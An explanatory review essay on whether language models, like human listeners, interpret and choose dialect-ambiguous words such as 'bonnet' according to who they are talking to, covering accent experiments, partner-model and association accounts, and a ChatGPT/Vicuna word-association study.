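# Whether language models interpret and choose words according to who they are talking to

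## How a word can mean different things to different people

Most speakers of British English take "bonnet" to mean the hinged metal cover over a car's engine, while most speakers of American English take it to mean a hat that ties under the chin. People with some experience of both varieties lean towards one sense or the other depending on who is talking. Large language models do something similar. When a user introduces themselves as American, a model connects "bonnet" with hats more often than when the user introduces themselves as British, and the words it picks for that user shift too. The reason is unclear. The model may hold some representation of the user, which then guides how it interprets their words. Or the word "American" earlier in the text may just raise the probability of hat-related words, without the model representing the user at all.

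The tests come from psychology. In *Accent modulates access to word meaning*, Cai, Gilbert and colleagues (2017) played such words to British listeners and found that the speaker's accent changed which sense came to mind. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2024) typed the same kind of words to ChatGPT and to Vicuna, a smaller open chatbot, and found a shift in the same direction.

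Such misreadings matter more when a model acts on requests instead of only answering them. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that receives an order for medium red pants. A British customer who writes that wants underwear, but an agent that follows American usage buys trousers.

### Words with two dominant meanings

In this literature, a dialect is a variety of a language, such as British English, and an accent is the way its speakers pronounce it. A cross-dialect ambiguous word is a word form, such as "bonnet" or "pants", whose dominant meaning differs between two dialects. "Gas" usually means the fuel for a kitchen stove in Britain and the fuel for a car in America. "Flat", as a noun, is a home on one floor in Britain and more likely a punctured tyre in America. The American and British meanings of such a word are the senses that dominate in each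 dialect.

Dominance is a matter of degree, and many people know both senses of a word. Before their first accent experiment, Cai and colleagues asked British and American raters how familiar they found each sense, on a scale from 1 to 7. For "bonnet", the British raters gave the car part 5.4 and the hat 4.2, while the Americans gave the car part 1.9 and the hat 4.9. The British ratings therefore favoured the car part by 1.2 points and the American ratings favoured the hat by 3.0, which adds up to a gap of 4.2. Words qualified for the experiment only if the preference reversed between the groups and the gap was more than two points, and 22 of the 44 candidates did.

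British raters knew the hat sense of "bonnet" fairly well, but American raters hardly knew the car-part sense. This matters for any experiment on the subject, because people can't shift their interpretation towards a sense they have never learned. If a language model was trained on text from both countries, its training data very probably included both senses.

### The interlocutor as speaker and as audience

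An interlocutor, or partner, is the person someone is communicating with, whether that person is speaking or listening. The interlocutor's background can matter in two ways. In comprehension, the interlocutor uses a word and the model must work out what they mean by it. "Bonnet", for example, can mean a hat or the hood of a car. In production, the model must choose a word for the interlocutor. It can call thin strips of fried potato "chips" or "French fries", and a home on one floor of a building a "flat" or an "apartment".

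This distinction can be hard to see in the experiments on language models, because the interlocutor types something in both comprehension and production tests. To test comprehension, Cai and colleagues had a simulated user type "bonnet", and the model replied with a related word. To test production, the user typed a definition and the model named the thing defined. The definition was clear enough, and the user's dialect mattered only for which name would suit them.

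Psychologists use the term "audience design" for the way people adapt what they say, and how they say it, to their listener. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, cite a 1987 experiment in which people described postcards of New York scenes. Participants used just the place names when they believed their listener was a fellow New Yorker, and gave fuller descriptions when they did not.

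Accommodation means becoming more like one's interlocutor in wording or style during a conversation. It differs from choosing words according to who the interlocutor is, though the two can look alike. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) measures accommodation in chatbots through features such as reply length and the share of new wording in each reply. A model that writes "flat" just after the user wrote it may only be echoing, but echoing cannot explain why a model writes "flat" to a British user who has never used the word.

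Models also have a default variety of English when a prompt gives no information about the user. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that American English dominates when a prompt asks only for English, and that asking for British English shifts the output but does not always remove the American leaning. Responses to an unidentified user are therefore a poor neutral baseline, and comparing responses to British and American users is more informative.

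An interlocutor's background can be stated or implied. In the 2024 experiments, the simulated user stated it by claiming to speak British or American English, naming a home country, and mentioning living and studying in London or New York. When the background is only implied, the model must infer it from spelling, vocabulary, cultural references or, in speech, the voice. Oh and colleagues point out that a single request for red pants gives the model almost no evidence of dialect, but over several turns users reveal their dialect through their vocabulary, spelling and grammar.

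### How one reply shows which meaning came to mind

The word association task indirectly tests which sense of a word like "bonnet" a listener has in mind, because asking outright would draw attention to the ambiguity. The participant receives a single word and replies with the first word that it brings to mind. The instructions to the chatbots use the example "milk", to which "cow" or "breakfast" would be a suitable reply. For "bonnet", the reply "hat" points to the American meaning and "car" to the British one. No surrounding sentence settles the meaning, so whatever the participant has gathered about the interlocutor can influence the reply.

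Someone then has to decide which meaning each reply fits. In the 2017 study, participants did this afterwards by choosing between two definitions for each of their own replies. For the chatbots, two native speakers of English sorted the replies without knowing which introduction had come before, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers left out replies that fit neither meaning, then calculated the proportion of the remaining replies that fit the American one. A single "hat" is weak evidence, since some people think of hats whoever is talking. The evidence is a difference in this proportion when the word stays the same and only the interlocutor changes.

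### What a language model does with earlier text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic operation is to assign a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. In the notation that Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, uses, the model is a conditional distribution

$$p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1}),$$

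where $x_i$ is the next token and $x_1 \cdots x_{i-1}$ is the context. A chatbot's reply comes from repeating this step, one token at a time. Whether a model answers "bonnet" with "hat" thus depends on the probability of "hat" given everything earlier in the conversation, including any introduction. Researchers often work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability, which measures how unexpected a word or message is. If an American introduction raised the probability of "hat" from 1/8 to 1/2, its surprisal would fall from 3 bits to 1 (with logarithms to base 2).

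Earlier tokens affect later predictions through attention. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, which the model revises layer by layer. At each layer, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, with weights that depend on the content of both. The vector for "bonnet" can therefore include information from "New York" several sentences earlier. In the models behind chatbots, information generally passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an introduction can change the vector for a word only if it comes before that word.

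The same word therefore gets different vectors in different contexts. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the vectors for words like "mouse" in a sentence about a cat and in one about a wireless computer accessory. They used three models, from the small GPT-2 to one with 32 billion parameters. The two vectors for a word differed most in the middle layers. To test whether these differences affected the model's predictions, they replaced the word's vector in one sentence with its vector from another. The predictions moved towards those for the sentence the vector came from. With "bonnet", an introduction or the user's way of writing would provide the context.

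A chat model also needs a way to keep track of who wrote what. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains that a chat is still a single sequence of tokens, with special control tokens marking structure such as where the user's message begins and where the assistant's reply should start. OpenAI's (2025) format for its gpt-oss models gives every message a role, such as user, assistant or system (for general settings).

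The effect of these marks varies between models. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical text in an assistant, a user or a system message and compared the resulting vectors. The vectors separated the assistant's messages from the rest in 13 of 25 models. A role mark also doesn't indicate whether the user comes from Leeds or Chicago, only that the message is the user's.

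### Two explanations

A partner model is a representation of the person one is talking to that guides how one interprets their words and chooses words for them. Psychologists call it a speaker model when it serves comprehension. On this explanation, the listener first uses evidence in the conversation to estimate what the person is like, for example that they are American. That estimate then affects how the listener interprets every later word the person uses, including words that carry no sign of dialect themselves. Wu and Cai argue that people use the same partner model for comprehension and production, so with an American partner they would be more likely to take "bonnet" to mean a hat and to say "apartment" rather than "flat". For language models, Andreas proposes that next-word prediction can lead a model to infer properties of the agent likely to have produced the text so far, and that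 these inferred properties then influence what the model generates.

The association account explains a model's interpretation of a word by the words around it, without reference to the person it is talking to. It starts from semantic priming, in which one word makes related words easier to process. For example, people recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor", a pair used in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024). Language models show a similar effect. *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020) gives the example of BERT, an early language model, completing the sentence "I want to become a ___". Priming would make "pilot" more probable when the sentence follows "airplane" than when it follows "table". More broadly, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites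 a correlation of −0.48 between a word's surprisal in GPT-2 and its similarity to the words around it, so more similar words tend to be less surprising. To explain "bonnet", the account needs an association with a combination of words, since America does not bring hats to mind in general. In text from or about America, "bonnet" tends to appear near words for headwear, and a model that has learned this pattern will favour "hat" when "New York" and "bonnet" are both in the context, regardless of who wrote "New York" or about whom.

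### Why the shift alone does not settle the matter

Both explanations lead one to expect the basic result,

$$P(\text{hat} \mid \text{American introduction, bonnet}) > P(\text{hat} \mid \text{British introduction, bonnet}).$$

An introduction that names a country, a city and a university describes a person and also adds several American or British words to the model's context. If the model's replies then change, the cause may be the description, the words, or both.

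Cai and colleagues attribute the chatbots' sensitivity to dialect to the way their architecture weights earlier tokens when predicting the next one. That is surely part of the explanation, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbots use a partner model, because a partner model and loose associations would both affect the prediction through attention. Contrasting a partner model with "mere statistics" doesn't help either, because any partner model inside a language model would also have come from training on text. The disagreement is over the narrower question of whether the earlier text affects the prediction through a representation of one particular person that applies to whatever that person writes or reads.

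The explanations predict different answers when the surrounding words suggest one meaning and the user's background suggests another, as when a British user mentions a holiday in New York and then asks about a bonnet. Another approach is to look inside the model with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to test whether some information can be read from them. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles from an artificial encyclopedia whose authors held different sets of beliefs, without labelling the authors. A linear probe on the network's state halfway through an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for one type, 89% of what it produced matched that type's beliefs. However, the network was continuing each article in its author's place, whereas a chatbot has to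 answer its user, so a partner model would have to keep the user's dialect separate from the chatbot's own.

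## How listeners use a speaker's accent to choose a meaning

Cai and colleagues ran five web-based experiments to examine how a speaker's accent influences which meaning a listener chooses. An American voice might make a listener more likely to take "bonnet" to mean a hat because the listener has formed a partner model of an American. The voice might also remind the listener of how the word has sounded in the past, or simply of America.

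### The accent effect and who shows it

In the first experiment, 57 British and 63 American participants did the word association task with 22 ambiguous words, mixed with 22 ordinary ones. Two women in their mid-twenties recorded all the words, one with a southern English accent and the other with an accent from the north-west of the United States. Each participant heard only one of the women, so that the task wouldn't draw attention to accents. "Bonnet" was used only in the second experiment, because the first required both groups to be somewhat familiar with both senses of a word, and the American rating for the car part was slightly too low.

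The participants' own dialect mattered more than the speaker's accent. Among replies that fitted one of the two meanings, Americans gave the American meaning 78% of the time and British participants 28%. Across both groups, 58% of replies fitted the American meaning when the voice was American and 48% when it was British. In separate analyses, the speaker's accent had a clear effect on the British group (p = 0.002, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if accent had no effect) and no detectable effect on the American group (p = 0.70).

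Cai and colleagues attribute this to experience. Of the British participants, 63% said they came across American English every day. Only 8% of the Americans said the same of British English, and 48% came across it less than once a month. Unfamiliarity with the British meanings can't fully explain the result, because in the earlier ratings Americans gave those meanings an average familiarity of 4.26 out of 7, close to the 4.50 that British raters gave the American meanings. The Americans probably lacked a sense of which meaning British speakers prefer. Someone can know that "flat" sometimes means a home without knowing that this meaning is more likely when the speaker is British, and without that knowledge a partner model can't help them choose a meaning.

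The contrast between the groups is uncertain, because a direct test of whether accent affected them differently was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). Cai and colleagues expected Americans to respond to accents they know better, such as northern and southern American ones, but tested only British participants after that.

### Stored sounds or a model of the speaker

The surface-detail account explains the accent effect without a partner model. On this account, people remember words together with how they sounded, including the voice and accent. A British listener has mostly heard "bonnet" in an American accent when it referred to a hat. When another American says the word, it sounds more like those remembered uses than the British ones, so the listener recalls the hat meaning.

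*Speaker effects in language comprehension* (Wu and Cai, 2024) reviews experiments that support this account. People recognised a repeated word more accurately when the same speaker said it both times. In another experiment, people heard words over background sounds such as a ringing phone or a barking dog, and changing the background sound later harmed recognition about as much as changing the voice did. Memory for spoken words evidently includes much that is unrelated to their meaning.

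The surface-detail account and the partner-model account make different predictions about individual words. "Fall" sounds quite different in British and American speech, while "mate" sounds more alike. If the effect depends on the sound of each word, it should be larger for "fall". If listeners work out where the speaker comes from and apply that to everything she says, the effect should be about the same for both words. In the first experiment, Cai and colleagues found no relation between how different a word's two pronunciations sounded and how far the replies shifted. But a null result from 22 words is weak evidence, so they designed a more direct test.

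For the second experiment, they blended the two women's recordings of each word in different proportions. A strongly accented version was 90% one accent and 10% the other, and a neutral version was half and half. When 39 British listeners labelled the recordings as British or American, they favoured neither label for the neutral ones. Another 73 British participants then did the word association task with 14 strongly accented ambiguous words and 14 neutral ones. Some heard all the accented words in a British accent, and the others heard them in an American accent. Both groups heard the same neutral recordings. Filler words with a 70% accent made the changes less noticeable, and the instructions attributed every word to a speaker called "Sarah". Afterwards, 59 of the 73 said they had heard only one speaker.

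Over all the ambiguous words, participants gave the American meaning in 33% of replies when the surrounding words had an American accent and 28% when they had a British one. The difference was also present for the neutral recordings alone (p = 0.036), with no sign that it was smaller for them than for the strongly accented ones. Because both groups heard the same neutral recordings, the sound of each word alone does not explain the effect. If the strongly accented words had shifted further than neutral ones from the same apparent speaker, that would have been evidence against a partner model.

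The experiment doesn't rule out a surface-detail explanation in which a neutral word sounds more American among American words, and so better matches the listener's memories of American speech. But the listener would then be using Sarah's accent on the other words to decide how this one sounded, which already goes some way towards modelling the speaker.

### A model of the speaker or a reminder of America

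Alternatively, an American accent might make the listener think of America in general, which would favour the American meaning of any word, whoever says it. Cai and colleagues took the idea from an experiment in New Zealand with stuffed toys. Listeners judged synthetic speech to be more Australian when toy kangaroos and koalas were in the room, and more like New Zealand speech when toy kiwis were, although the toys carried no information about the speaker. Such a general bias is the closest human counterpart to the association account of language models, so the third experiment is the most relevant of the five.

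In this experiment, 119 British participants heard half of 20 ambiguous words and read the other half, in mixed order. The voice was British for 65 participants and American for 54. Another 34 participants only read the words. If the accent created a general bias, it should have affected the written words as well, whereas listeners who had formed a model of the woman speaking had no reason to apply it to words she didn't speak.

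The accent had a much larger effect on spoken words than on written ones. Participants gave the American meaning to 33% of written words when the voice they heard in between was American and 30% when it was British, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). For spoken and written words together, the figures were 35% and 28%, which implies roughly 37% and 26% for spoken words alone. In the statistical analysis, an American voice about doubled the odds of the American meaning for spoken words and raised them by about a quarter for written ones. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.010 for the interaction).

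A difference that could be chance is not evidence that the accent had no effect on written words, because the experiment may just have been too small to detect one. Cai and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. They used the approximation

$$\text{BF} = e^{\Delta \text{BIC}/2},$$

where BIC is a score for how well a statistical model fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter, and ΔBIC is the difference between the two hypotheses' scores. For written words, the Bayes factor was 12.2 in favour of no accent effect. For spoken words, it was 244.7 in favour of an effect. These correspond to BIC differences of about 5 and 11.

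The figure of 12.2 is substantial, but this approximation tends to favour the simpler hypothesis when an effect is small, and the written words leaned three points in the same direction as the spoken ones. A slight general bias could therefore exist alongside the partner model, though it would explain only a small part of the accent effect.

Compared with participants who only read the words, those who heard the American voice gave more American meanings and those who heard the British voice gave fewer. So a British voice influenced even British listeners, who are apparently slightly more open to American meanings when they hear no accent.

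Unlike the spoken words, the written words were not attributed to anyone. They were also not speech, so a bias that applied only to listening would produce the same pattern. A stricter test would present the written words as the speaker's own. Wu and Cai describe a similar experiment with foreign accents, in which briefly hearing a speaker's accent changed participants' brain responses to written sentences attributed to that speaker. People can therefore apply what they have learned from a voice to text, although that study concerned foreign accents in general and not British and American meanings. Text alone may be a weaker cue, since *Large language models but not humans are sensitive to the implied...* found no shift in people who had to infer a typing partner's dialect.

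### Timed judgements and the size of the effect

Word association gives participants time to think, so they could consider both senses of "bonnet" and deliberately pick the one that suits the accent. Cai and colleagues made this harder in their last two experiments by asking for fast judgements.

In the fourth experiment, 120 British participants heard an ambiguous word and, the moment it ended, saw a related word such as "CAR" or "HAT". They pressed a key to say whether the two were related. They were faster and more accurate with British meanings overall, but they were also faster (p = 0.044) and made fewer errors (p = 0.005) when the meaning matched the speaker's accent.

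In the fifth experiment, another 118 British participants decided whether whole sentences made sense, such as "The mechanic needed to repaint the whole bonnet". Another version used the hat meaning, with a woman ironing her daughter's bonnet. The ambiguous word came last, so participants could answer as soon as they understood it. They were again faster (p = 0.038) and made fewer errors (p < 0.001) when the accent fitted the intended meaning.

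The gains in speed barely pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the errors are stronger evidence. Together, they make slow deliberation an unlikely explanation. They are not evidence against the surface-detail account, which would predict the same results.

All these effects are small. Over the first three experiments, British listeners gave the American meaning to 34% of the ambiguous words they heard in an American accent or among American-accented words, and to 26% when the accent was British. The gap was ten percentage points in the first experiment and five in the second. The first gap may be slightly inflated, because Americans made up 32 of the 57 people who heard the American voice but 31 of the 63 who heard the British one.

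Even with an American speaker, British listeners chose the British meaning about two times in three. Cai and colleagues treat accent as one of several influences, weaker than the listener's own habits. Recent experience is another. In earlier research by some of the same psychologists, people who had heard "bark" in a sentence about a tree were considerably more likely to think of trees when they heard the word again tens of minutes later. A language model that switched from mostly car-part interpretations to mostly hat interpretations because of a user's introduction would be reacting far more strongly than the British listeners did to an accent.

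### Two speakers taking turns

The accent effect was about as large at the start of the experiments as at the end, so listeners seem to have identified the speaker's dialect within a few words and kept to that judgement. This is easy with only one speaker. Cai (2022), in *Interlocutor modelling in comprehending speech from interleaved interlocutors of different dialectic backgrounds*, made it harder by having each listener hear both a British and an American speaker.

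The accent effect was similar whether the speakers' words came in separate blocks or alternated unpredictably. Listeners can apparently keep models of two speakers ready and switch between them from one word to the next.

In a second, preregistered experiment, Cai examined how listeners know which model to use. The accent effect was larger for words that British and American speakers pronounce more differently. It was no larger when the speakers differed in gender than when they didn't, even though a man and a woman are easier to tell apart by voice than two women.

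This second result is the opposite of what the 2017 experiments found, but the two can be reconciled. Listeners who hear a single speaker have only one model of the speaker to apply, so the accent of a particular word doesn't matter, whereas listeners who hear two have to decide who said each word, and a strong accent makes that easier. But the surface-detail account also predicts a larger effect for more strongly accented words, so the best evidence against it is still the neutral recordings of "Sarah", where listeners believed they were hearing one person.

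Cai's listeners seem to have judged each word to be British or American and then applied what they knew about that dialect. The result for gender is hard to explain if they had a separate model for each person, because they could surely have used a man's and a woman's voice to tell the speakers apart. Wu and Cai distinguish between a demographic speaker model, which represents a group such as Americans, and an individual one, which represents a familiar person. The listeners in the accent experiments seem to have used something close to a demographic model. Wu and Cai regard the two models as ends of a continuum, with listeners starting from the group and refining the model as they get to know the person.

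Evidence on whether listeners model individual speakers comes from other tasks and is mixed. In a 2003 experiment by Metzing and Brennan, listeners had settled with a speaker on a name for an object, such as "the shiny cylinder". They were slow to find the object when that speaker then called it "the silver pipe", but not when a different speaker did. By contrast, *When one speaker's broccoli is another speaker's cauliflower* (2022) found no evidence that listeners took a change of speaker into account. In its experiment, listeners first heard a non-native speaker use wrong names for things and then heard a native speaker, who should not be expected to make the same mistakes.

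Evidence about speakers' age also supports the surface-detail account. Walker and Hay tested words that older people use more, such as "knitting", and words that younger people use more, such as "lifestyle". Listeners recognised them faster when the age of the voice matched. How often each age group used a word predicted the size of the effect, but people's ratings of how "old" the word seemed did not. Walker and Hay concluded that the voice was matching stored memories of the word. Wu and Cai reply that people might use a partner model without being able to report what is in it. They propose that both mechanisms operate, to a degree that depends on the task. That seems reasonable, but a theory that allows any mixture of the two is hard to refute unless it also predicts how much each contributes.

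### Brain responses to unlikely speakers

Electrical activity recorded from the scalp can show how soon a listener takes the speaker into account. Researchers align the recordings to the start of a critical word and average them over many sentences. An N400 is a negative deflection that peaks around 400 milliseconds after the word begins and is larger when the word fits its context badly. A P600 is a later positive deflection, which researchers often interpret as a sign that the listener is dealing with an error.

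In *The Neural Integration of Speaker and Message* (2008), Van Berkum, van den Brink and colleagues played sentences to 24 Dutch listeners. They had recorded each of 160 sentences in a voice that suited it and in one that did not. For example, a child said they drank wine every evening before going to sleep, or someone with an upper-class accent mentioned a large tattoo. Each sentence suited both speakers equally well up to the critical word ("wine" or "tattoo"). The critical words lasted about 520 milliseconds on average, and the mismatches produced an N400 brain response that began 200 to 300 milliseconds in, before listeners had heard the whole word.

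Van Berkum and colleagues found that when a sentence didn't fit its speaker, listeners showed the same kind of response as they did to nonsense such as "Dutch trains are sour and blue". They concluded that listeners use information about the speaker while they are still putting the meaning together. An older theory holds that listeners first work out what a sentence means and only then consider who said it. If that were right, a mismatch with the speaker should produce a later response, possibly of a different kind.

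These sentences test what listeners expect a person to talk about, not which sense of a word they choose. An experiment by Martin and colleagues, which Cai and colleagues cite, is closer to the case of "bonnet". Listeners had more difficulty with "holiday" in an American accent and with "vacation" in a British one.

The results of the brain studies are also easier to explain by association than those of the accent experiments. A child's voice might make wine-related words less available in general, whoever says them. Van Berkum and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no comparison like the written words in the third accent experiment.

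Other researchers, such as Lattner and Friederici, have found a P600 instead of an N400, in their case when a woman's voice said "I like to play soccer". Wu and Cai (2024), in *When a Man Says He Is Pregnant*, suggest that the response depends on whether the listener can accept the sentence as it stands. They analysed recordings from 60 Mandarin speakers who listened to 80 sentences in synthetic voices. Some sentences went against a stereotype, such as a man saying he was going to have a manicure, and others went against biology, such as a man describing his first pregnancy.

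The stereotype mismatches produced an N400 of about 0.9 microvolts. The biological mismatches had no clear effect in the main analysis of the N400 time window, but later produced a P600 of about 1.4 microvolts. The N400 was also smaller in listeners who scored higher on openness, a personality trait that tends to go with less stereotyped thinking. Wu and Cai found no such relation between openness and the P600. Listeners hold different stereotypes, so a partner model built on stereotypes would differ between them in this way.

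This explanation fits some of the earlier conflicting results, since several of the studies that found a P600 included biological mismatches, such as an adult who needed to see a paediatrician. It fits the soccer example less well, because a woman who plays soccer goes against a stereotype at most. Wu and Cai suggest that the design of that experiment, with few speakers and no neutral sentences, led people to listen for errors. The two kinds of mismatch may also differ only in degree, since listeners rated the biological ones as much less plausible. But plausibility ratings did not predict the size of the response among the stereotype mismatches, though that comparison may have had too little data to show a relation.

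If the P600 does reflect an attempt to correct an error, listeners could be correcting either what they heard or their impression of the speaker. For example, a listener who hears a deep voice describe a first pregnancy may decide that they misheard the word, or that the speaker is a woman. Wu and Cai's data do not show which correction listeners made.

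## Word meaning when a language model is told who is speaking

In their 2024 study, Cai and colleagues adapted the accent experiment for chatbots. ChatGPT and Vicuna took only typed input at the time, so the simulated user stated their dialect instead of speaking with an accent. Both models matched the human pattern. The experiment was one of 12 on human-like language use, and the researchers preregistered all of them, putting their materials and planned analyses on record before collecting data. ChatGPT matched the human pattern in 10 of the 12 and Vicuna in 7.

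Both models are now several generations old. The ChatGPT test used the version of 15 December 2022, about two weeks after launch, which presumably ran on GPT-3.5. Vicuna had 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Its developers had trained it further on more than 70,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT, so it is not a fully independent second case.

### The experiment

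A computer script played the user. Each introduction named a dialect, a country, a city and a BA course, which was at King's College London for the British user and at the City University of New York for the American one. After the model replied, the user explained the word association game and typed the first word. The model's reply to the introduction stayed in the conversation, so anything it wrote about London or New York also became part of the context.

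The researchers took 36 ambiguous words from the accent experiments. ChatGPT received all of them in one session, mixed in random order with 20 ordinary words, while Vicuna received one word per session, straight after the instructions. The researchers ran each word 1,000 times with each model. They kept the default temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, so a model could answer the same word differently on different runs.

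Most of these replies were repeats, so the two native speakers who sorted them judged each distinct reply to a word only once, with definitions of both meanings in front of them. They disagreed on 15.5% of these distinct replies, compared with 5.1% in the paper's experiment on word choice. Some associations are hard to assign, such as "clothes" as a reply to "pants", which would suit both meanings. But the judges didn't know which introduction had come before each reply, so their mistakes are more likely to have blurred a real difference than created a false one.

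| | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| American meaning after the British introduction | 36% | 33% |
| American meaning after the American introduction | 46% | 62% |
| Trials excluded | 12% | 40% |
| Words per session | 56 | 1 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

### The size of the shift

ChatGPT gave the British meaning more often than the American one even to an American user. The American participants in the first accent experiment gave the American meaning 78% of the time, though for a different selection of words. ChatGPT's low share of American meanings is surprising because *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* reports that the text models write leans strongly American, though how much varies with the model and the context. Cai and colleagues did not include sessions without an introduction, so it is unclear whether the American introduction raised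 the share of American meanings, the British one lowered it, or both.

How large the shift is also depends on how one measures it. The odds of the American meaning are its probability divided by the probability of the British one. Going by ChatGPT's overall percentages, the American introduction multiplied these odds by

$$\frac{0.46/0.54}{0.36/0.64} \approx 1.5.$$

The statistical analysis estimates the effect within each word. Its coefficient is 1.85, which multiplies the odds by $e^{1.85} \approx 6.4$. For Vicuna, the two figures are 3.3 and 16.

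Both figures can be right if the introduction made little difference to most words. Multiplying the odds by 6.4 would take a word from 28% American replies to 71%, but it would take a word from 1% to only 6%, and a word already at 99% can hardly rise. The average shift could therefore be ten points if about a quarter of the words changed a lot and ChatGPT answered the rest nearly the same way for both users.

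ChatGPT's ten-point effect equals the effect of accent on people in the first accent experiment. But when Cai and colleagues analysed the chatbots' and human listeners' replies together, the chatbots were significantly more sensitive to the interlocutor. The coefficients from that analysis imply that an American accent multiplied people's odds of choosing the American meaning by about 1.6, while an American introduction multiplied ChatGPT's by about 6 and Vicuna's by about 15. These results probably differ because people vary, so their replies to most words include both meanings, and a modest change in the odds shifts many of those replies. A single model is more likely to repeat the same few replies, so shifting as many takes a larger change in the odds. Cai and colleagues also point out that they told the chatbots the user's dialect, whereas listeners had to work it out from a voice.

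### Excluded replies and repeated runs

The researchers excluded replies that fitted neither meaning or contained no association. If Vicuna's exclusions were equally common after both introductions, the American meaning still rose clearly, from about 20% to 37% of all its trials.

However, the paper gives only one exclusion rate for each model, and the rate could have differed between introductions. For example, Vicuna might have given the American meaning in 26 out of 100 trials after either introduction, but the British meaning in 52 trials after the British introduction and only 16 after the American one. The share of American meanings among the counted replies would still rise from 33% to 62%, and the average exclusion rate would still be 40%. In that case, the American introduction would have made Vicuna give the car meaning less often, but not the hat meaning more often.

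ChatGPT's lower exclusion rate doesn't rule out the same thing, because its shift was also smaller. That would require exclusion rates of about 23% after the American introduction and 1% after the British one. These are extreme cases, and even in them the introduction influences the replies. The data are public, so anyone could check.

The 1,000 runs per word are repeated samples from one model's probabilities, whereas 1,000 human listeners would differ in their experience of British and American English. The runs make the estimate of those probabilities very precise. If ChatGPT's runs were independent, chance variation between them would give each of its overall percentages a standard error of at most about 0.4 points. The low p-values suggest that the same version of ChatGPT would show a shift with another set of similar words. However many runs there are, the experiment tested only two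 chatbots, so it provides little evidence about whether chatbots in general do this.

With so many runs, even a small difference can be statistically significant, as a rise from 91% to 93% was in the word-choice experiment. A few of the paper's other analyses are clearly faulty. One, from a test of whether models notice errors in trivia questions, has a standard error of 0.00 and a test statistic of 677,303, which suggests that the software failed to fit the statistical model properly. The figures for word meaning look normal by comparison, and shifts of 10 and 29 points are too large to be a by-product of the number of runs.

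### The effect over a session

ChatGPT's sensitivity to the introduction weakened as the session went on (p = 0.002), and American meanings also became less common overall. Listeners in the accent experiments showed no such decline. Cai and colleagues suggest that the introduction lost influence as the conversation got longer.

A chatbot with a stable partner model should still favour American meanings 50 words after a user says they are American, because the user's nationality has not changed. The association account explains the decline more easily, because the introduction makes up less and less of the context as words and replies accumulate. But ChatGPT might instead have formed a representation of the user and then relied on it less as other text came in. The comparison with listeners is also not quite fair, because they heard the accent again with almost every word, whereas ChatGPT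 received the introduction only once.

The decline makes it hard to compare the two chatbots. Vicuna received only one word per session, soon after the introduction, while a word in ChatGPT's session came, on average, after 27 or 28 others and the replies to them. This difference may partly explain Vicuna's much larger shift. ChatGPT's earlier replies could also have affected its later ones. For example, once it had answered a few words in their British senses, those replies were part of the context for the next word.

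### What the introduction contains

Cai and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the names "American English" or "New York" in the introduction could change which tokens are likely to follow "bonnet", and so make a reply like "hat" more probable. This is essentially the association account.

The experiment had no condition in which the same names described someone other than the user. Such a condition would have served as a control, as the written words did in the third accent experiment, where the voice barely affected words that the speaker hadn't said.

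Research on people shows how an experiment with written introductions can separate the effect of the person described from the effect of particular words in the description. Wu and Cai describe a study by Fairchild and Papafragou in which participants read a short biography of a speaker and then rated how much sense the speaker's written sentences made. Participants were more lenient about odd statements, such as "some people have noses with two nostrils", when the biography described a non-native speaker of English. In a further experiment, both biographies described someone who had moved from China, but only one mentioned a strong accent. Participants were lenient only towards the speaker with the strong accent, so their leniency evidently depended on how well they thought the person spoke English, not on the mention of China.

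The chatbots may also have treated the introduction as an instruction. Because a user's home city and degree course have no obvious place in a word game, a chatbot trained to be helpful could take "I am an American English speaker" as a request to play in American English. The model is then told to reply with what it itself thinks of. The reply "hat" could therefore mean that ChatGPT understood the user's "bonnet" as a hat, or that ChatGPT had started using American English itself. The reply would look the same in both cases, but only the first is an interpretation of the user's word.

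### Whether the models had memorised the effect

The training data for ChatGPT and Vicuna may have included the original accent study, or at least its abstract. The models could then have learned from it that Americans associate "bonnet" with hats, and the experiment would only have tested their memory of the literature. Cai and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the 13 words that research papers had used as examples. With the remaining 23 words, ChatGPT still gave the American meaning in 46% of replies to the American user and 36% of replies to the British one.

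The corresponding check for Vicuna is unreliable. Its published coefficient, standard error and test statistic for 23 words are identical to those for all 36. That is very unlikely to happen by chance, so someone probably copied the original figures by mistake. Most of the figures in the equivalent check on the paper's priming experiment are also identical to the originals.

ChatGPT's result makes it unlikely that the effect came from remembering examples in research papers. But dictionaries, travel guides and lists of differences between British and American English also cover this vocabulary. A model could have learned from such a list that the American "hood" of a car is a "bonnet" in British English. People need this kind of knowledge too, so it is not a flaw in the experiment. Someone who has learned it from a list can still apply it to a particular person, or can just associate the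 words on the list with one another.

### Recent text without a change of speaker

Another experiment in the same battery measured how far a model's interpretation of a word can shift when the speaker stays the same. ChatGPT and Vicuna first read 44 sentences that were unrelated to one another, then did the word association task with 39 ambiguous words, such as "post", which can mean a job or mail. For a third of these words, one of the sentences had used the word in its less common meaning, as in a man accepting a post in an accountancy firm. For another third, the sentence was the same except for a synonym, so the man accepted a job. The remaining words had no related sentence.

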